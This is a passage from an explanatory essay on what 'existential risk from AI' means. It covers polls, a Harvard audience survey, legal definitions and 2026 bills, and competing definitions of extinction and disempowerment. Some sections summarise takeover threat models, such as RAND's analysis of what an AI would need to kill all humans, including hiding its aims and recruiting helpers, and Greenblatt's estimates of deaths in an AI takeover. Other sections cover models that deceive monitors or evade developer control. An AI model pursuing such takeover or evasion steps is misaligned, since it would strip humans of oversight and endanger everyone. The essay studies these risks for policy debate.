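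| CBS News, September 2026 | Worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people" | A majority | Concern, but not about extinction |
| Politico, September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 15% small, 7% none | Possibility and likelihood, mixed |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% likely | Likelihood |
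| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Likelihood |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | The voter's two most important issues | 6% include AI | Priority |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 18% very, 28% somewhat concerned | Concern |

### Possibility, concern and likelihood

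Few people rule out extinction. In 2023, 10% of Americans told YouGov that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and in 2026, 7% told Politico's pollsters that there was no risk. These answers reveal little about how likely people think extinction is, because someone who thinks the danger is negligible can still accept that it exists. Quinnipiac's wording is also easy to agree with, since a system that "could potentially threaten" survival may be unlikely to threaten it, let alone end it.

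A question about concern can be read as being about how bad an outcome would be or about how worried the respondent is. Someone who thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, but gives it a one-in-a-million chance, would say she is very concerned on the first reading and not concerned on the second. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore give opposite answers.

Answers to YouGov's poll suggest that many respondents did not weigh probabilities at all. Early on, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race ought to be concerned that it will end, so at least a fifth of respondents gave inconsistent answers. Naming a cause also raised the answers in Grace and colleagues'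 survey, but in YouGov's poll the same people answered both questions. Some may have become more worried as the poll reminded them of one catastrophe after another.

Concern was much less sensitive to other changes. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults asked about AI ending humanity right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll dropped that earlier question to avoid frightening people first, and found the same 46%. This case therefore offers little support for the complaint that pollsters frighten people into worrying about extinction.

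The two recent figures for likelihood, 53% and 27%, are harder to reconcile. The gap seems more likely to come from the wording than from a change in opinion, since belief in extinction would have had to halve in about seven months of rapid progress in AI. Respondents might take "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of whatever makes people human, while "go extinct" is harder to read loosely. The samples and answer options may also have differed.

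Answers also depend heavily on the time period. In the 2023 poll, 18% of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within ten years, and 51% thought so when the period was a thousand years. The share of people who call an outcome "likely" with no period given therefore can't be compared with Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

Liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives have not. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Politico's poll found a smaller divide, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

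Unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't seem to explain the worry. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Some of that difference may come from age, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned and 30% of those aged 65 or over.

### Extinction against other problems

Polls find much lower levels of concern about AI when people have to choose between issues. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause extinction, and that 25% thought so but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both. They make up roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the 6% of all voters who named AI, although rounding makes the exact ratio unreliable. Expecting extinction apparently makes very little difference to whether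 a voter treats AI as an important issue.

The "don't care" in Jain's title goes too far, because voters who can choose only two issues may pick the cost of living and health care while still caring a good deal about a third. Still, extinction would kill them and everyone else, so it is surprising that they didn't choose it. Some of these voters may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician could prevent it. Others may have called it likely without believing it in the way they believe their rent will go up.

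AI ranks higher when people rate each danger separately, but it still doesn't come first. In YouGov's 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth by concern among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). It was just ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%). In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race. Far more were concerned about its effects on misinformation (84%), privacy (83%) and children's development (79%).

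The best evidence of what people have in mind comes from Quinnipiac's poll, in which respondents chose between two concerns. Slightly more than half were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and a third about autonomous agents doing so. Many Americans who call AI a threat to humanity are therefore thinking mainly of misuse, while Coxon and Hubinger were talking about systems that nobody can control. The worries that AI researchers reported to the UCL team also leaned towards misuse.

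Worry about the speed of AI is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view in October 2026, but people can hold it because of concerns about their jobs or electricity bills. The September warnings also did not change every opinion about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

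### A survey before and after a talk

Surveys of AI researchers couldn't show whether the arguments for existential risk persuade people or only attract those who are already worried. An event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026 offers a little evidence, because the organisers asked the audience the same questions before and after it heard the case for extinction risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of two audience surveys. At the event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

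Kestin and Soares based their main question on Grace and colleagues' general one about extinction or disempowerment, but made two changes. They told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answer was a conditional probability. Someone who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 50% to this question and 10% to the original. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges. Only one was below 5%, and the middle one, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which is an inviting choice for someone who has no idea.

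Before the talk, the median answer was in that middle range, roughly ten times the AI researchers' 5%, and the mean was 50.5%. The altered wording must account for some of this gap, but the respondents had also chosen to attend a talk on why everyone will die, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

After the talk, the median moved up one twenty-point range, to 60–80%, but the mean rose only to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range as before, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. Those who had previously heard "a little" about the arguments changed most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to establish anything about experts.

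So the arguments can persuade people who haven't met them before, at least for the evening, whether or not they are sound. A good speaker on the other side might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates, but there was no second audience to test this. Respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than people who knew little, which is surprising if the arguments had already persuaded them. Perhaps everyone who chose to come was already worried.

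Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was 93% before the talk and 96% after it. They compare this with 70% agreement among American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People can agree with the sentence without giving up another priority, which is why 70% of voters can call reducing this risk a global priority while only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

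### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics would prefer the public to hear less about extinction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics worry that, because attention is limited, a reader thinking about killer machines will care less about biased algorithms or disinformation.

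Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. If the critics were right, the catastrophic headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. Those headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks, but concern about present harms did not fall. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, which is consistent with the polls.

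With so many participants, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have noticed a large effect. But people can tell a researcher they are very concerned about everything, even though they have limited time to read, campaign or write to their representatives. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than months of coverage. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

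The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction distracts governments, funders and newspapers, which arguably matters more to the critics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the argument that institutions are distracted. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and helps companies steer discussion towards the future, all of which draws attention away from present harms.

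Each step of the argument is open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear didn't cause the investment. More investment doesn't necessarily mean less attention to current harms, and companies often talk about those harms because the harms damage their brands. These objections weaken the argument but don't refute it, because nobody can run an experiment that varies which headlines governments read.

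Some people who want more public pressure for AI regulation have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction achieves too little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (November 2025) argued that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They found that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Ten months later, Coxon's post showed that a warning about extinction can reach an enormous audience. This does not refute Trippenbach and colleagues' claim about sustained mobilisation, because that audience may not stay interested.

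The polls above are all American, and people elsewhere may understand the question differently. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North have made extinction the central fear, while poorer countries already face serious harm from technology. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation campaigns predate large language models. The article doesn't dismiss existential risk, but raises the question of whose livelihood is at stake when people treat that risk as the most important one. It makes a case about what deserves attention and doesn't survey Kenyans, who might be as worried about extinction as Americans are.

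## What policymakers and laws mean by the question

Policymakers who ask whether AI is an existential threat usually want to know whether the state must act, which legal power it would use and what measurable harm would justify using it. A growing number of American lawmakers called for new rules after Anthropic employees warned of extinction in September 2026, according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026). One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026).

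Laws need terms that officials and judges can apply. A regulator would struggle to prove in court that a company had endangered humanity's long-term potential. Most laws therefore replace "existential" with a threshold far below extinction, such as a number of casualties or a monetary amount of damage. A company can report a "catastrophic risk" to California without suggesting that humanity is in danger.

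### Legal definitions

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is the narrow reading, so a permanent world dictatorship would not count. The definition has no minimum probability. The Act defines global catastrophic risk separately, as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

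The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", but much more loosely. This definition includes threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", so on a literal reading the collapse of one country's power grid might qualify. An earlier version of the bill mentioned threats that could "lead to human extinction", but the enacted definition does not. It doesn't require any deaths, and its examples include threats from "emerging technologies". Someone who cites the Act to show that American law treats AI as an existential threat may therefore be relying on this looser definition.

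The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress every ten years, but it places no duties on AI companies. The department has published its first assessment, as Pielke noted in *Global Existential Risks*.

California went much further in regulating companies, but with a much smaller harm in mind. State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" by a harm and a cause, and both must be present. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

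- giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Summaries sometimes leave out this structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists help with weapons and evasion of control alongside the deaths, as if any one of them were enough on its own.

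SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

New York now uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act unless California's text replaced it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor compromised by adopting much of the Californian text. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education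 (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also excludes falls in the value of shares from property damage, because otherwise a drop in the stock market might have counted as a catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without a casualty threshold. The risk must come from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from a model's reach or from negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale". The definition refers to the market because the EU passed the Act under its treaty power to harmonise rules for its internal market. The Act does set a threshold for computing power, presuming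 that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its 2025 chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. It describes this as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could happen without anyone dying.

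The Bletchley Declaration is the vaguest of these texts. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models and mentions problems of control. It doesn't define "catastrophic" and creates no legal duties, which probably made it easier for rival governments to sign.

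### An attack that kills 60 people

Suppose terrorists with no training in chemistry get detailed help from a frontier model, make a nerve agent and release it in a railway station, killing sixty people. The last column of the table gives the likely answer under each text.

| Text and term | Outcome | Size of harm | Cause | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022, "existential risk" | "human extinction" | Everyone | Any | No |
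| US Act of 2022, "global catastrophic risk" | Harm or setback to "human civilization" | Significant "at the global scale" | Any | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | Death, serious injury or property damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Help with certain weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or evading control | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant effect on the EU market, including through harm to safety or society | No number, but able to spread "at scale" | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | Probably, if the model could help others do the same in the EU |
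| EU Code of Practice, loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No number | For example, misalignment, deception or self-replication | No, because the model did what its users wanted |
| Bletchley Declaration | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No number | Misuse or unintended problems of control | Arguably, but with no legal effect |

Under California and New York law, the attack is a catastrophe because it has 60 victims, above the threshold of 50, and uses a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. It is nowhere near existential, because the victims are less than one in a hundred million of the world's population and humanity would easily survive.

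Small changes to the case can reverse the answer even if the same number of people die. If the terrorists used conventional explosives, the attack would not meet the Californian definition unless the model had acted without supervision or evaded control. The attack also would not count if the model had only repeated instructions that were already public, or if the terrorists had poisoned 60 people in separate incidents with no other casualties. The threshold of 50 could also have been different. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set it at more than 100 people, so 60 deaths alone would not have been enough.

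The threshold is only a minimum, however, so a model that evaded its developer's control and killed everyone in a single incident would also meet the Californian definition. The definition can therefore include extinction, but it puts extinction in the same category as an attack that kills 60 people. Someone who reads that a company has found a "catastrophic risk" needs to ask whether the company means extinction or something much smaller.

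### What a threshold gains and loses

A threshold makes a law easier to enforce. A court can decide whether an attack would injure more than 50 people without deciding what counts as humanity's potential or whether a future without humans would be bad. Companies also know more precisely what to look for. People who disagree about extinction can support the same law, because many safeguards that would stop a small biological attack would also help stop a large one.

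Regulators can enforce a law that has no numerical threshold for harm. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act even though "systemic risk" has no minimum number of deaths. But without a threshold, companies have more room to dispute what the term means, and the outcome depends more on officials' judgement.

Thresholds for harm also don't settle how probable the harm has to be. California and New York require a "foreseeable and material" risk but give no percentage. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 for the first and 8,000 for the second. Yet a judge might well call the 1% chance material and the one-in-a-million chance too remote to consider, so the law could give more weight to the risk with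 fewer expected deaths.

The more serious omission is the slow erosion of human control, which could permanently disempower people without ever crossing a threshold like California's. There would be no single incident, perhaps no deaths, and no AI evading control, because people would have given control away.

Some provisions in California and New York apply before 50 people are hurt. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". These rules could give early warning of a model that acts against its developers, but not of people losing overall control while every model does what its owner wants.

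The Code of Practice comes closer to covering gradual disempowerment because it includes losing the ability to shut down a model and has no casualty threshold, but it deals with one company's model at a time. A threshold for gradual disempowerment would have to measure something else, such as whether a government could still run its hospitals and courts after switching off the AI systems they use.

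### Losing the race to a rival state

Some officials use the language of existential threats for a different danger, which is that a rival state will win the competition for advanced AI. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called competition with China "an existential struggle over what life will look like in the 21st century". He meant the competition in general, but others have applied similar reasoning to AI. In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He feared that if China did not pause too, Americans might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

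In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also proposed calling AI in general "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He may therefore not mean the hypothetical technology that researchers call superintelligence.

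Chinese leaders have spoken about both competition and safety. In 2018, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was strategically important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, telling the World Economic Forum that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless they work.

People who fear extinction often want to slow AI development, while people who fear losing the AI race usually want to speed it up. Losing the race could also be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense if the winner could impose a permanent world dictatorship. If the winner only became richer and stronger, its rivals might suffer badly, but humanity could recover. Officials rarely specify which outcome they expect, so it helps to ask what the winner could do and whether anyone could later undo it.

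The definition of "existential" can change which policy looks safer, even when the forecasts stay the same. An official might think that, if the United States carries on, there is a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control and a 2% chance that China imposes a permanent world dictatorship. If the United States pauses alone, she expects those chances to be 8% and 6%. The pause would lower existential risk from 10% to 8% if she counts only extinction, but raise it from 12% to 14% if she also counts dictatorship.

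An agreement with China might lower both risks. Roll Call reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee Gallagher used to chair, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement could appeal to people with either fear, provided each country could check that the other was complying.

### Bills and orders in 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the proposal closest to the technical meaning of "existential". They announced it on September 3 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), shortly before that month's public alarm. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of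 tasks, or that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The definition had apparently changed by the time they unveiled the bill on September 23. Associated Press' *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". If that description is exact, the first part no longer covers systems that only match humans. This could matter a great deal, because someone could argue that the best current models already match humans across a broad range of tasks.

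Sanders and Casar define the systems they want to ban by what those systems *could* do, so the government would not have to wait for casualties. Such a capability is hard to prove, because regulators can't safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. The bill partly addresses this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. But a model that can deceive people may be very far from able to rule them, so a ban on precursors could cover many systems that pose no existential risk. Even this bill might not address a gradual loss of control to less capable systems, since none of them would have planned it.

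The bill's supporters don't all describe the danger the same way. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months, which is below California's threshold for deaths, but it caused far more than $1 billion in damage. Humanity recovered from Chernobyl, so the comparison supports concern about catastrophic risk better than it supports a permanent ban to prevent disempowerment.

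Sanders also organised a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Axios, the subject was AI's "extraordinary dangers", which could mean anything from cyberattacks to extinction, so a senator's attendance is little evidence of which danger worried them. The Associated Press reports that the bill has poor prospects in a Republican Congress.

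In a June 2026 executive order, the Trump administration instead called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Export controls are based on national security and foreign policy, so the department doesn't have to show that a model would kill any particular number of people. This lets the government act early, but companies have little way of knowing in advance what will trigger the controls.

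Anthropic proposed a much stricter test in a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds match California's, but the reported list of causes is shorter. The nerve agent attack in the railway station would seem to fall outside it, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

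Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The bill would also override laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

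The government should arguably have to meet a demanding test, because a president could use a looser power to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks the draft reflects how the administration has treated Anthropic. He also credits it with useful provisions on containment failures and on AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft did not include everything the company wants to become law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

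Replacing California's "material" with "imminent" is the change that matters most for existential risk. A danger that grows over several years might not count as imminent until there is too little time to respond, which is part of what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". If Evan Hubinger was right that existing models posed little risk, the government probably could not have used the draft's test to block any of them, however dangerous their successors might be.

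## Rewriting the question so that it has an answer

Two people in conversation can settle the terms of the question in a few minutes, though legislators need months to agree on a threshold. The terms to settle are the outcome, the cause, the kind of AI system, the conditions assumed, the period and the kind of answer wanted. If the two people leave one of these open, they may disagree without noticing that they are discussing different things.

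In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues each briefly answered the title question. Three said no and two said yes. Sarah Bentley said no because she thinks any threat would come from the people who write, fund and regulate AI. Seyedali Mirjalili said yes because he fears that people will use AI to destroy civilisation. Both think the danger lies in human behaviour, and they give opposite answers largely because only Mirjalili counts human misuse as a threat from AI.

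### The outcome

The biggest choice is whether to ask about extinction alone or to include permanent disempowerment, as Bostrom's and Ord's definitions do. The broader question covers more of what worried people fear, but extinction is easier to recognise because nobody has to judge whether it is permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add a third outcome, a collapse from which survivors could never rebuild civilisation. They warn that evidence for one outcome does not automatically support another. For example, an AI that could destroy every government would still need a way to kill everyone who was left.

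RAND's 2025 study investigated how hard that last step would be. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked whether AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. So would a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people, because more than 800,000 would remain and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but it would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave them nowhere.

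Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, came to a similar view in 2023 from the history of extinctions. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and they argue that AI can do none of these on its own. People supply its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. They accept that this could change if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, but they expect people to have a chance to intervene at each step towards such an economy.

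That dependence may not last, since companies have commercial reasons to automate those industries, and an AI could wait until they do. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect no extinction soon than to expect none at all.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. After German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that had gained control could then take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people. The Germans had an army in the country, so the death toll alone doesn't explain the surrender, but the example supports the claim that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does. The objection also weakens one of Vermeer's requirements, because an AI that nobody could resist wouldn't need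 to hide anything, but it doesn't explain why an AI in control would want everyone dead.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover wouldn't have to cause human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that AIs with all the power and no interest in human survival would kill people as a by-product of rapid industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, so even a slight preference for it might be enough. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction, and the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive. One reader replied that he couldn't put the chance of AIs caring even a little above 10–15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths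 or extinction, partly because humans would fight back.

If Greenblatt is right, someone who counts any AI takeover as existential should give a probability about four times as high as someone with the same beliefs who counts only takeovers that end in extinction. "Disempowerment" needs defining too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the word for something that happens to individual users of AI, and treats humanity's permanent loss of influence as a more structural form of it.

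### Whether a peaceful replacement would count

People can agree on the facts of an outcome and still disagree about whether it is good. Suppose that over several centuries people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left, and conscious AI systems inherit a flourishing civilisation. This is literally extinction, but whether it is a success or a catastrophe depends on whether one values intelligent, happy life of any kind or humanity in particular.

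Researchers usually settle this by choosing a definition. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects must define continuity and revise the classification. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, writes about "humanity" rather than all sentient beings, a choice she describes as pragmatic. Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if humans make an informed decision to stop existing or to change themselves into something very inhuman. Making consent decisive seems reasonable, but it raises the question of whose consent counts, since a generation might choose freely after earlier generations had left it few alternatives.

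Suppose two forecasters both give a 3% chance that AI kills everyone by some date and a 4% chance that it peacefully replaces humanity. One counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes and reports 7%, while the other counts only the first and reports 3%. Their answers differ only because they define the term differently, so learning more about AI would not settle the disagreement. They would do better to report the two probabilities separately and let readers decide which to count.

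### The cause

Someone asking how worried to be wants to know the total risk from all causes. For deciding what to do, it is more useful to ask about a single cause, because the safeguards against terrorists differ from those against a machine that resists correction. If nobody specifies the cause, the disagreement between Bentley and Mirjalili can continue indefinitely.

The question can also specify how the catastrophe unfolds. Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if superintelligence would cause an abrupt, large-scale event, and accumulative if many smaller harms would weaken society until some trigger caused a collapse it could not recover from. In her accumulative example, set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack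 cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the AI systems involved would have been an existential threat by itself.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread disruption around the globe. Interconnection explains why a collapse might reach everywhere, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from COVID-19. Her scenario makes a stronger case for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and she allows for that weaker reading herself.

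*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route that involves no collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, much of the pressure to keep people satisfied disappears. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they don't depend on their taxes.

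Competition may keep people from stopping this even if they notice it, and remedies may only move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

In the mild version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people have little say over the economy or the government, though they might be rich and safe. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and this could plausibly end in extinction. Anyone asking about gradual disempowerment has to specify which version they mean, because many people would be willing to live under relative disempowerment.

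In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accepts that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback between different parts of society, but objects that in their accounts all of it makes the danger worse. He expects people to resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

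The history of resistance helps Jedlička's case less than it seems to. The loom-breakers lost, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Strikers have leverage because employers need them, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. They also think AI surveillance could stop unrest before it starts. The differences between regions are a stronger objection, since a country that kept people in control would show others that it could be done. Jedlička thinks disempowerment is one of several possible paths, and that the gradual scenarios make it look too smooth.

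*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a more specific mechanism. Each time institutions bypass human judgement, they lose some of their ability to exercise it, until people can still vote but no longer have the expertise to contest AI's decisions. This might explain how one government loses control, but not why every government would.

A forecaster who asks about the gradual route also has to supply a test for it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A forecaster could use these figures to show that human influence was falling, but not that it was permanently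 lost.

### The kind of AI system

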